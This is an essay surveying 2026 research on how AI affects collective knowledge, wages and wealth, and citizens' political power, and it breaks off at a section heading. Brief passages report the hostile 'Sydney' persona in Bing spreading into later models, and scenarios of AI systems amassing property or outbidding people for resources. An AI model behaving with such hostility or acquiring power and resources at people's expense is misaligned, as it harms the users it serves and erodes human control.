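Programmers asked 1,442 questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. Some of the decline came before chatbots, since questions fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. Hostile moderators, whom many users blame according to Techzine, are a poor explanation for the 92% fall between 2022 and 2025, because people had already complained about them for years.

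Stack Overflow replies that the number of questions is a poor measure of its value. That is partly true. People can still read the site's old questions, of which there are about 24 million, and a beginner's question that others have already answered adds nothing to general knowledge. The drop in questions matters much more if people have also stopped asking new and difficult ones.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to sort a sample of questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Advanced questions rose from about 15% of the total before ChatGPT to 54% three years later, while basic ones fell from 33% to about 7%. Easy questions declined mainly on popular topics, where AI had the most material to learn from. Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists.

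Advanced questions make up a larger share of the total, but the total has shrunk so much that programmers now ask far fewer of them. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, programmers asked about 16,700 advanced questions in an average month of 2022 and about 1,800 in December 2025, a fall of almost 90%. The calculation is rough, but the percentages would have to be badly wrong for the number of advanced questions to have held steady.

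Questions are also only useful to others if someone answers them. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. Users who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers. Those who had mainly asked questions began to write more answers, but askers accepted a smaller share of them. These answers also increasingly resembled ChatGPT's. Regular answerers may have written less simply because they had fewer questions to answer.

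*Coding Alone?* found a related change on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Programmers' individual output became less closely linked to how much they took part in public discussion and review. The model implies that this would happen if programmers can now do their own work with less help from other people. Public exchanges between people from different projects fell less than other kinds, which is somewhat reassuring.

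None of these studies shows that programmers as a group know less. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that people may have moved their reasoning to private chats and company wikis. An AI company might also learn from its users' chats and pass on the lessons through its next model. In that case the knowledge would survive, but the company would control access to it.

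### Wikipedia and Reddit

The evidence from Wikipedia is much weaker. Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 to write versions of 2,206 popular, recently created articles. They compared articles that closely resembled the AI's version with those that did not. After ChatGPT's release, the similar articles lost views relative to the others. They also seemed to lose edits, but that difference was not statistically significant.

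Among articles up to six months old, activity on the similar ones hardly changed once Lyu and colleagues had allowed for other factors, while activity on the dissimilar ones rose. ChatGPT may have prevented a similar rise, but this relative loss is not evidence that Wikipedia shrank. More recently, Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8% over a year, PPC Land reports. In the model, however, contributions maintain general knowledge, and fewer readers do not necessarily mean fewer contributions.

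Evidence from Reddit, a large discussion site, points against a decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities where people ask for practical advice, such as legal or technical help, with 90 hobby communities. The study used the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 3.4%.

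Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found apparent effects as large as those other researchers had attributed to AI, because different kinds of communities were already growing or shrinking at different rates. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years. Earlier trends could also account for part of the early 25% estimate for Stack Overflow, but are unlikely to explain most of the later collapse.

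The main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI. In a later comparison, posts in advice communities were up 24% by 2024–25, but Google had meanwhile changed how it presented Reddit's content, which may have brought in new users. AI-written posts do not seem to explain the rise, because their share grew only two or three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. So far, people have largely stopped asking questions in public in one field, programming, and there is little sign that this has happened everywhere.

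### People who would keep learning

In the model, everyone is identical and responds to the same incentives, and nobody's main job is to produce general knowledge. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out older people whose role is to look after what a community knows and pass it on. Anthropologists think grandmothers did this for much of human history, using a lifetime of expertise to help their families survive. A senior doctor who writes guidelines or trains students does something similar. Because she isn't doing this to solve a problem of her own, AI that solves such problems gives her no reason to stop.

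Robbins is right that, mathematically, the stock of general knowledge cannot fall to zero if a few people keep adding to it regardless of what everyone else does. In the worked example, if they added a tenth of what the whole community used to add, X would settle at about 2.8. People would then succeed about 87% of the time, compared with 68% without AI.

It is less clear that these older experts would keep contributing, or that others would replace them. The regular answerers on Stack Overflow, a close equivalent, wrote fewer answers after ChatGPT's release. If AI takes over the cases that beginners learn from, today's senior doctors may have few successors. Robbins's objection is therefore strongest for the next few decades.

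Kallel and El Louadi object more broadly that collapse depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls, which nobody has measured. The threshold α − 1 = 1/4 means collapse is stable only if a 1% fall in the reward makes people cut their effort by more than 4%. Doctors, lawyers and engineers are unlikely to respond so strongly, since they must complete years of training and can lose their licence for bad work, but a hobbyist who wants an app to stop crashing might. Some fields could therefore lose their general knowledge while others keep it.

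Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the response by studying firms that introduce AI assistants at different times and recording how much their employees contribute to public knowledge before and after. Researchers would also have to check whether employees use the time they save to contribute in other ways. A programmer who no longer spends her afternoon on a crash might write better documentation, which could add more to general knowledge than her old questions did.

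### When AI adds to general knowledge

In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 and its predictions of protein structures contradict this assumption. Kallel and El Louadi cite the protein predictions as an addition to what all biologists know.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension of the model. In this version, AI adds a constant amount of "synthetic data", information generated without human effort, to the stock of general knowledge in each period, so the stock never reaches zero. More accurate AI advice still reduces the stock because it discourages people from learning.

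In the worked example, AI that supplied a tenth of what people used to add would also keep success near 87%, because the mathematics is the same as for Robbins's grandmothers. Such a small contribution is enough because a small stock of knowledge loses little as it goes out of date. The loss per period is roughly Σ²X², so halving the stock cuts the loss to about a quarter. The prediction of total collapse therefore depends on assuming that AI adds nothing, and we now know that this assumption is false in some fields.

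Acemoglu and colleagues think synthetic data works best where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. A computer cannot so easily determine whether a treatment is safe over 20 years or why a teaching method fails in some schools. Someone has to observe patients and pupils, and AI can help only if it has access to those observations. Even a correct AI proof adds little to general knowledge, as the model defines it, until people can use it in their own decisions.

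The basic model also assumes that people must supply the general knowledge themselves. But a patient can benefit from the right pill without understanding her disease, and a programmer can paste in a correct line of code that she couldn't have written. If AI has both kinds of knowledge, people may keep making good decisions even as they understand less, contrary to the model's prediction. They would also depend on the AI more completely, which is a reason to worry about enfeeblement.

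The AI's own general knowledge could then go out of date. Kallel and El Louadi predict that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people stop contributing. This follows from their simplified version of the model. In the original, the AI's accuracy stays the same, and decisions get worse because people lack general knowledge. To test the prediction, researchers could compare AI advice on old software, which programmers discussed in public for years, with advice on software released after those discussions stopped. The AI might do equally well on the new software by reading the manual and running the code.

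AI models trained on the output of earlier models can also become less accurate and less varied, which is called model collapse. Unlike model collapse, which is a fault in the AI, knowledge collapse results from people's choices and could happen even if the AI worked perfectly. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a separate model in which people choose between doing a task themselves, using AI and doing nothing.

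### The proposal to limit AI's accuracy

In the model, a little AI is good for people, but very accurate AI makes them worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who adds random noise to AI advice. The regulator first blocks the advice completely, so people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. The regulator then allows AI again, but permanently limits its accuracy to the level that is best in the long run.

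*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes the two-phase policy as generally necessary. According to the paper itself, however, the ban is unnecessary if general knowledge is still high enough.

In the worked example, the best permanent limit is about τ = 0.25, which would keep long-run success at about 71%, only three percentage points higher than with no AI. Without a limit, success would average about 77% over the first 100 periods, though it would fall throughout. The limit gives a higher average only over a longer future. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by their average results over an endless future, so a gain that lasts 76 periods doesn't affect their judgment. People who care more about their own lifetimes, or who expect AI to start adding to general knowledge, could reasonably reject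 the limit.

A limit on AI accuracy would also be very hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no company has a reason to make its product worse, and that a country that imposed a limit alone would fall behind others. Accuracy is also hard to define for a system that answers every kind of question. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic, since governments already regulate medical and financial advice. But deliberately giving patients worse advice to preserve doctors' knowledge 50 years from now would be hard to justify to those patients.

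Both papers favour helping people pool what they learn, for example through public forums, open repositories and professional networks. In the model, this always makes people better off, because the same effort teaches more of them. But pooling may not keep up with AI. With α = 1.2, the effective size of the group that shares knowledge would eventually have to grow about twelvefold to offset each extra unit of τ. The same applies if AI does the pooling, so AI that makes knowledge easier to find would not necessarily prevent a collapse.

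### One AI or many

AI can also pool knowledge badly. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when AI learns from people's beliefs and people then learn from the AI. In the paper's model, each person starts with one piece of evidence about some quantity, then repeatedly adjusts her belief towards those of the people she listens to. Everyone eventually agrees, and the "learning gap" is the difference between the belief they agree on and the average of all the original evidence.

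For example, suppose eight people in one community start with estimates that average 100, and two people in another start with estimates that average 150. The average of all ten is 110. If everyone gives too much weight to the larger community, they might settle on 105, a learning gap of 5. An AI could narrow the gap by giving the smaller community its proper weight. But if it learns from what people say after they have talked to each other, it may repeat the larger community's view to everyone and widen the gap.

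If the AI updates slowly, its designers can choose how much weight to give each group so that people learn better across a broad range of societies. If it updates too fast, no choice of weights does this reliably, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced. Giving a minority more weight can improve learning when communities are moderately separate but can worsen it when they are very separate.

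In this model, local sources that each specialise in one topic or community, such as local newspapers, always improve learning, and replacing them with a single global AI makes people worse informed about at least one topic. Competition between AI companies might not solve this problem if their models are as alike as the chatbots in the creativity tests.

Nobody in the model gets new evidence after the start, which leaves out an important safeguard. In reality, a farmer who follows bad advice will see her crop fail and can tell her neighbours. She can also correct the AI, as long as she still recognises that the advice was to blame and the AI's owner has some reason to listen.

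## Whether income and wealth move to the owners of AI

An AI that millions of people consult earns money for its owners. Pessimists expect these earnings to grow until little is left for people who work for a living. They often fail to distinguish between a fall in workers' share of income, a fall in wages, and a greater concentration of wealth, though each can happen without the others.

Suppose an island produces $100 million of goods a year and pays $60 million of that in wages. New machines then raise production to $200 million and wages to $90 million. The labour share has fallen from 60% to 45%, but workers earn 50% more. Wealth becomes more concentrated if one family owns the machines, but not if every islander has an equal stake in them.

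### How the labour share can fall while wages rise

Economists study this with a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from its capital (machines, buildings, software) and its labour. A standard one is:

Y = [0.4·K^ρ + 0.6·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace workers with capital. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 5% more capital per worker when σ is 0.5, and about 15% more when σ is 1.5.

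If firms pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is (0.4/0.6) × (K/L)^ρ. When K and L both start at 1, output is 1 and workers get 60% of it. With σ = 1.5, ρ is 1/3, so a tenfold increase in capital with the same number of workers raises the ratio from 0.67 to 0.67 × 10^(1/3), or about 1.44. The labour share falls to 1/2.44, or 41%.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output | Labour share | Wages | Total income from capital |
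|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.6 | 94% | × 2.4 | × 0.24 |
| 1.5 | × 3.1 | 41% | × 2.1 | × 4.6 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | × 4.6 | 13% | unchanged | × 10 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, a tenfold increase in capital cuts its owners' income by three-quarters. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel) compares them to the owners of oases in a desert, who dig new wells until water is so plentiful that it sells for almost nothing. If the elasticity is 1.5, the same increase lowers labour's share of income by about a third while wages double.

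Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review that covered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found this result very robust for the United States. But the studies date from 1961 to 2017, when machines could not write a report or debug a program. AI may well have raised the elasticity since then. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds this plausible, although he rejects most of Trammell and Patel's conclusions.

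### When AI can do the whole job

In the table, the machines multiply but don't gain new abilities, so wages never fall. Wages can fall when a machine takes over work that only people could do before. If a translator charges $40 an hour and an AI does the same work equally well for $2, her clients have no reason to pay her more than $2. When the cost of running the AI halves, the most she can charge also halves.

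The cost of running an AI includes what its owner could earn by using the same chips for something else. If owners could earn $60 an hour by using their chips to design drugs, they wouldn't rent them out for translation at $2 an hour, and a translator might keep earning $40 an hour even though the AI could do her job. Human work therefore keeps some value while computing power is scarce. As companies build more chips, the rental price falls towards the cost of making and powering them, and this protection weakens.

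The resulting wage may not be enough to live on. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Paul Crowley asks why anyone would employ him if AI did everything he does better and "for less than it costs me to eat". Cheap AI would make many goods cheaper, so a low wage would buy more of them. Rent is harder to lower because AI cannot make more land in city centers.

### The labour share in the United States

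Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

The figure is not comparable with the 60% in the example because gross domestic income also includes taxes on production, the earnings of the self-employed and the money that firms need to replace worn-out equipment. Replacement matters more as firms buy more AI chips, which soon go out of date. Suppose total income is $100, of which $50 goes to employees. If firms then earn $3 more but spend all of it on replacing chips, the employees' share drops to 48.5% even though the owners are no richer.

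AI is also too recent to have caused most of the decline. Krugman (2026) writes in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that for 25 years the US economy has increasingly rewarded wealth rather than work. He expects AI to speed this up because money that would have built houses and factories now goes into data centres, which employ very few people. He thinks mass unemployment is unlikely but expects wages to grow more slowly and says they might fall after inflation.

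In Krugman's mechanism, investment in data centres would reduce the demand for workers even if the AI inside them turned out to be useless. Because the effect comes from the investment, it could fade when the building boom ends, whereas competition from AI that can do people's jobs would not.

### Jobs for young workers

The clearest sign that AI is replacing workers may be a lack of jobs for beginners, because firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement*, August 2026). In France, firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but the Banque de France found no discernible fall in total headcount (*Generative AI: the first changes in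 the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026).

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. According to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026), youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests the cause is something that affects all young workers, such as a weak economy.

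Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, gives more reasons for doubt. Research suggests that working from home may explain most of the US slowdown, because firms find it harder to train and supervise new staff remotely. An Australian government report found that young people's employment had mostly held up. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall in early-career jobs in exposed occupations.

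The Danish result is the most informative because it compares firms that use AI with firms that do not. It is not conclusive, since a firm without AI might stop hiring because it is losing customers to a rival that has it. Together, the studies support a fall in hiring for some exposed jobs, but AI's part in it is uncertain. Even a modest fall could do lasting damage if novices learn from experts in these jobs, as they do in Ide's model.

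### Whether AI spreads expertise

The economist David Autor expects AI to help middle-income workers. As Gardels explains in *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, Autor thinks nurses, designers and production managers could use AI to draw on knowledge that only doctors or other specialists used to have. This would make their work more valuable and support middle-class wages.

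Several experiments fit this prediction. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished in about 40% less time and produced work that evaluators rated 18% better. The gap between weaker and stronger writers also shrank. Guillermo Cruces and his colleagues gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem. Without AI, the more educated people did much better, but Leigh reports that AI closed about three-quarters of the gap.

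*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents in their ordinary jobs, after their company gave them an AI assistant that suggested what to say. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, while the best agents gained little. After two months in the job, agents with AI did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. During outages, when the assistant gave no suggestions, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they had it, so some of them had apparently learned from it.

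None of these results shows that the weaker workers earned more. If an agent resolves 30% more problems, her employer can raise her pay, cut its prices, keep the profit or employ fewer agents. The assistant had also learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, so their skill became part of a product that somebody else owned, which made them easier to replace.

Automation's effect on a worker's pay may depend on which of her tasks it takes over. Autor and Neil Thompson found that automation can raise wages when it removes tasks that need little expertise, and lower them when it removes the expert ones, according to Shaw's (2026) Financial Times column *هل يخلق الذكاء الاصطناعي «طبقة فقيرة للأبد»؟*, published in Arabic. For instance, software that does a surgeon's paperwork gives her more time for operations that hardly anyone else can do. A satnav, by contrast, replaces the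 expertise of a taxi driver who has memorised the city, so anybody with a licence can compete with him.

Autor's optimism therefore depends on what companies build. Jennifer Harris, a former economic official in the Biden administration, agrees that they could design AI to make expertise more valuable, but thinks that "so far it's doing the opposite" (Daniel, 2026, *We are witnessing the rise of a new aristocracy*). The experiments also tested AI that still needed a person to use it. A tool that raises a novice to a veteran's level stops benefiting the novice once it can do the work without her.

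### Who owns the capital

Income inequality can rise even as wages become more equal. A junior accountant's pay may catch up with a senior colleague's, but if their firm spends more on AI and less on accountants, the gain goes to shareholders. Leigh adds that a few AI companies could act like toll road owners, charging every bank, law firm and retailer for access.

At present, few people would receive much of this money. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* reports the economist Branko Milanović's calculation that almost 60% of households in the United States get practically no cash income from capital. The share is more than 70% in most other advanced countries and about half in Norway, South Korea and China. These figures exclude the benefit of living in a home one owns, but a home will not pay its owner more when AI companies do well.

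A higher capital share would therefore probably make incomes less equal. Milanović, in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, calls this likely but not certain, because the middle class might also come to own profitable capital. He adds that owners can lose too, since AI could make older kinds of capital worthless, and firms could invest so much in AI that the profit on each dollar falls even as total profits rise.

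The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1% of American households held a little under a third of all household wealth in 2025, up from a little under a quarter in 1989. Most of that increase came before ChatGPT, but AI now contributes a great deal to the largest fortunes. Kinder (2026), in *It's Time to Build the Breakwater*, reports that Anthropic's stock market listing in November was the largest in history and that investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion. According to the economist Gabriel Zucman, 19 households added $1.8 trillion to their wealth in two years, or nearly $95 billion each. (His estimate comes from a New York Times essay that the forum user intercst quotes in *AI spending makes sense if most of the labor cost disappears*.)

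That $1.8 trillion is only about 1% of what American households own, so it changes the distribution at the very top much more than the share held by the top 1%. It is also partly uncertain, since share prices depend on profits that AI companies may never make. The Stone Center (2025) warns that estimates of very large fortunes are not very reliable, partly because some of the richest people hide money in tax havens. Krugman worries about these few owners in particular, because a falling labour share adds to the financial and political dominance of a small, extremely wealthy class.

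### Skilled work as a way up

For the past 40 years, many Americans have become owners of capital by first earning a high salary. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) reports that about 3% of the US population is in the top tenth for income from work, income from capital and total income, a share that has grown steadily since the early 1980s. In Mexico the share is below 1%, because rich people there seldom live on salaries and successful doctors and lawyers seldom own much capital.

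Having both salaries and investments makes these families very secure, because they can fall back on their investments if they lose a job and on their salaries if the market falls. The Italian edition of the essay, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, puts their income from capital at about $20,500 per person in 2022, or more than $80,000 for a family of four.

Milanović and Gilman argue that AI threatens this arrangement. Suppose a young lawyer saves $30,000 of her salary every year and earns 5% on it. After 30 years she has about $2 million. If AI takes over most legal work before she starts, she can't enter the upper class this way, while a classmate who inherited $2 million keeps the money.

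Milanović earlier suggested that the group might grow, since its members can afford to buy shares in the most profitable companies. The two predictions are compatible if the group grows at first because more of today's professionals buy shares, and newcomers later become unable to join. The evidence so far covers only the group's past growth, which may owe more to high pay in finance, law and medicine than to anything AI will change. The predicted change would appear first in the savings of people in their thirties, since older professionals have already bought their shares.

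### Inherited wealth under full automation

Trammell and Patel consider the extreme case, in which AI and robots can do all work. Capital can then produce without workers, so accumulating more of it does not lower its return as it did in the past. Capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income figure would rise to 0.75. But much of poorer people's wealth is in their homes, which would gain little from automation, and 42% of Americans own no shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might reach 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for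 South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would keep growing if the rich saved more or earned higher returns. For example, if one family has $10 million that grows by 7% a year, and another has $100,000 that grows by 5%, the first goes from being 100 times as rich as the second to about 257 times as rich after 50 years. One reason to expect such a difference, according to Trammell and Patel, is that small investors cannot easily buy into private companies. These companies now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic, for example, but only after its early investors have made their fortunes.

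Nobody could catch up with the rich by working or founding a company, because machines would do both better. Inheritance would then largely decide who was rich, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Poor countries would also lose their best way of catching up, since they have grown by putting cheap labour to better use. Leigh already sees a threat to India and the Philippines, which sell services such as customer support to richer countries.

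Albrecht objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. Owners add capital only while its return covers depreciation and still rewards them for saving. If σ = 1.5 in the production function, and capital earns 12% a year at first, loses 5% to wear and obsolescence, and has to leave savers with 4%, the return falls to the required 9% once the capital stock has roughly doubled. Accumulation then stops, with the labour share at about 54%. For capital to grow without limit, σ would have to exceed about 4.2. Albrecht also argues that fast progress makes equipment obsolete sooner. If capital lost 7% a year instead of 5%, the threshold would rise to about 11.5.

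These calculations assume that the machines never improve. Trammell and Patel expect robots that build more robots, and returns many times higher than today's, which would easily meet the requirement. Their conclusion therefore depends on how productive such machines become and whether land, energy or materials run short. Bond and Kremens (2023) also treat the outcome as open. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, they derive a condition that determines whether all income goes to capital as machines come to do every task.

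Mowshowitz accepts Trammell and Patel's arithmetic but rejects their assumptions that humans will go on owning the capital and that somebody will enforce their property rights once AI is far more capable than any human. If AIs could own property, they would probably end up with most of it. He also doubts that inequality matters in itself, and would happily accept great wealth and a life without ageing while other people owned galaxies. He takes more seriously the worry that the very rich would turn their wealth into political power.

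Inheritance might also break up large fortunes. If a rich couple and all their descendants have four children each, every great-grandchild inherits a sixty-fourth of the fortune. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* lists this among eight reasons to doubt that today's inequality would last forever, but treats it as a weak one because some families would keep their fortunes together. It gives more weight to the possibility that voters would be less patient with unemployed plutocrats once the economy no longer needed them.

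### The "permanent underclass"

In San Francisco, many people who work in AI talk about a coming "permanent underclass". City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who describes a belief that people have only a few years to build wealth before machines can do all work and "we will get frozen in our current class positions". CuencaHighLife, which reprinted her essay, quotes a 23-year-old start-up founder who thinks this may be humans' last chance to take part in innovation.

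Sun notes that most economists and AI experts do not expect this, and City Journal says flatly that no such class is coming. Shaw is more cautious. He considers the industry's predictions speculative, including an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within five years. But he thinks a milder version could come true, in which most of the gains go to owners and a few highly skilled employees. He cites a study of patents from the early 2000s, which found that workers received 30 cents of each dollar of value added by a new invention, and that most of it went to employees who were already well paid.

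Shaw also describes how lost income could cause lost ability. People on low incomes invest less in education and training, and research suggests that a fall in parents' wages can hold back their children's skills. If AI lowered the pay of less skilled workers, their children might learn less and have even less to offer employers. This would support the claim that the two halves of the argument reinforce each other, although the research does not concern AI.

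People usually answer fears of an underclass with historical examples. Firstlinks' *There will be no permanent underclass* points out that farms employed 90% of American workers in 1790 and employ less than 2% today, yet the other 88% are not idle. This shows that machines can take over most existing jobs without causing unemployment, but it does not refute the claim about Strong AI, because tractors could not do the factory and office jobs that farm workers' children moved into. Milanović (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, describes a paper by Matthew Lowenstein that compares people to horses. People found more and more uses for horses over the centuries, but the number of horses collapsed once machines could do everything they were kept for.

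Workers can also suffer for a long time before new jobs appear. The economist David Ricardo told the British Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, writes that Ricardo had changed his mind by 1821. Better jobs that came generations later would not have helped a weaver who lost his living that year.

The least certain part of the claim is that the underclass would be permanent. Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote. Sun calls an underclass "a policy choice". This view and Moravec's idea of taxing robot industries to support everyone both assume that people whose work nobody needs still control their government.

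## Whether people who are not needed economically lose political power

A plan to tax AI profits and share them works only as long as people can make their government carry it out. Governments have always needed things from the people they rule, mainly work, taxes, soldiers and enough consent to keep order without constant force. This gives people leverage because they can strike, evade taxes, desert or ignore a curfew. But if AI does the work, earns the taxable profits, fights the wars and polices the streets, these refusals would have little effect on the government.

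The history of the vote partly supports this reasoning. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, during a war for which it had conscripted millions of them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Being needed also does not guarantee power. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved, and foreigners who cannot vote do most of the work in Qatar. So the claim has to be that people who already have political rights will lose them, or find them worthless, once nobody needs their work.

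*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for calling such a loss permanent. People must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. If a government had ignored voters for ten years but they could still remove it, their loss would not count as permanent.

### How influence could fade in the economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose political power gradually, without an AI rebelling or anyone plotting to take over. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also because institutions cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

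Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they want to earn money, and she can buy it because somebody pays for her work. If AI replaces workers, most spending will come from the owners of AI or from AI systems themselves, and firms will produce what those buyers want. People might still live well. Suppose households now spend $70 of every $100 in the economy, roughly the American figure. If the economy grows tenfold and household spending doubles, people buy twice as much, but their share of spending falls from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The worse case is absolute disempowerment, in which AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

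Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could sustain a harmful ideology without many human followers. As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak evidence, since people spread Sydney's outbursts because they found them funny or alarming.

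A state funded by taxes on AI profits gains less from having educated, productive citizens. It may also face less restraint if AI replaces human police and soldiers, who have families among the public and can refuse an order. If AI drafts and interprets the law, people may need AI to tell them what the law is. Elections would continue, but politicians might depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

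These institutions can keep each other in check, as when governments regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence governments. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to sway both governments and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one area can also create one in another. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

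The paper also links lost power to lost ability. People and firms may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, which makes replacing people easier and more necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues describe enfeeblement similarly, but in this paper's account the loss begins before AI can do the job.

These arguments rest on incentives whose strength nobody has measured. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how much human participation institutions can lose before people's influence becomes critically weak. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The advances of 2026 make that assumption more plausible technically, but it is less safe politically, because voters and governments would have to allow each further step.

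### The comparison with states that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without needing their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future with Strong AI to these "rentier states", which live on income from a resource such as oil. It argues that powerful organisations look after people for two reasons, which are that people bring in taxes or profits and that they can help to remove those in charge. Oil weakens the first reason, because better schools do not increase oil production. AI could do the same in every country. For example, parents might still prefer human teachers, but a government that gained nothing from an educated workforce would have less reason to pay them.

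Living conditions vary widely among oil states, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled throughout by an autocrat who had taken power in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper that also compares oil states with AI, therefore wrongly includes Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

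The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's ruler had more reason to fear his people and bought their support with public services. Omanis therefore kept some leverage even though the state did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones, because such a government could spot a revolt early and defeat it.

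Norway is the best-known exception. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the country's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and Drago and Laine think few countries could copy it.

They also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022 the OECD average was 11.5%. If that share climbs towards the roughly 30% that Norway gets from oil, or the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets, governments will depend on AI companies much as those states depend on oil. The indicator measures only a government's incentive to neglect its people, since Norway relies heavily on oil revenue and still treats its people well.

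AI could be worse for people than oil because it does not run out and because oil states still need human soldiers and officials. But it could also be better in one respect, because a chatbot can help citizens challenge a tax demand or organise a campaign.

### What research on oil and democracy finds

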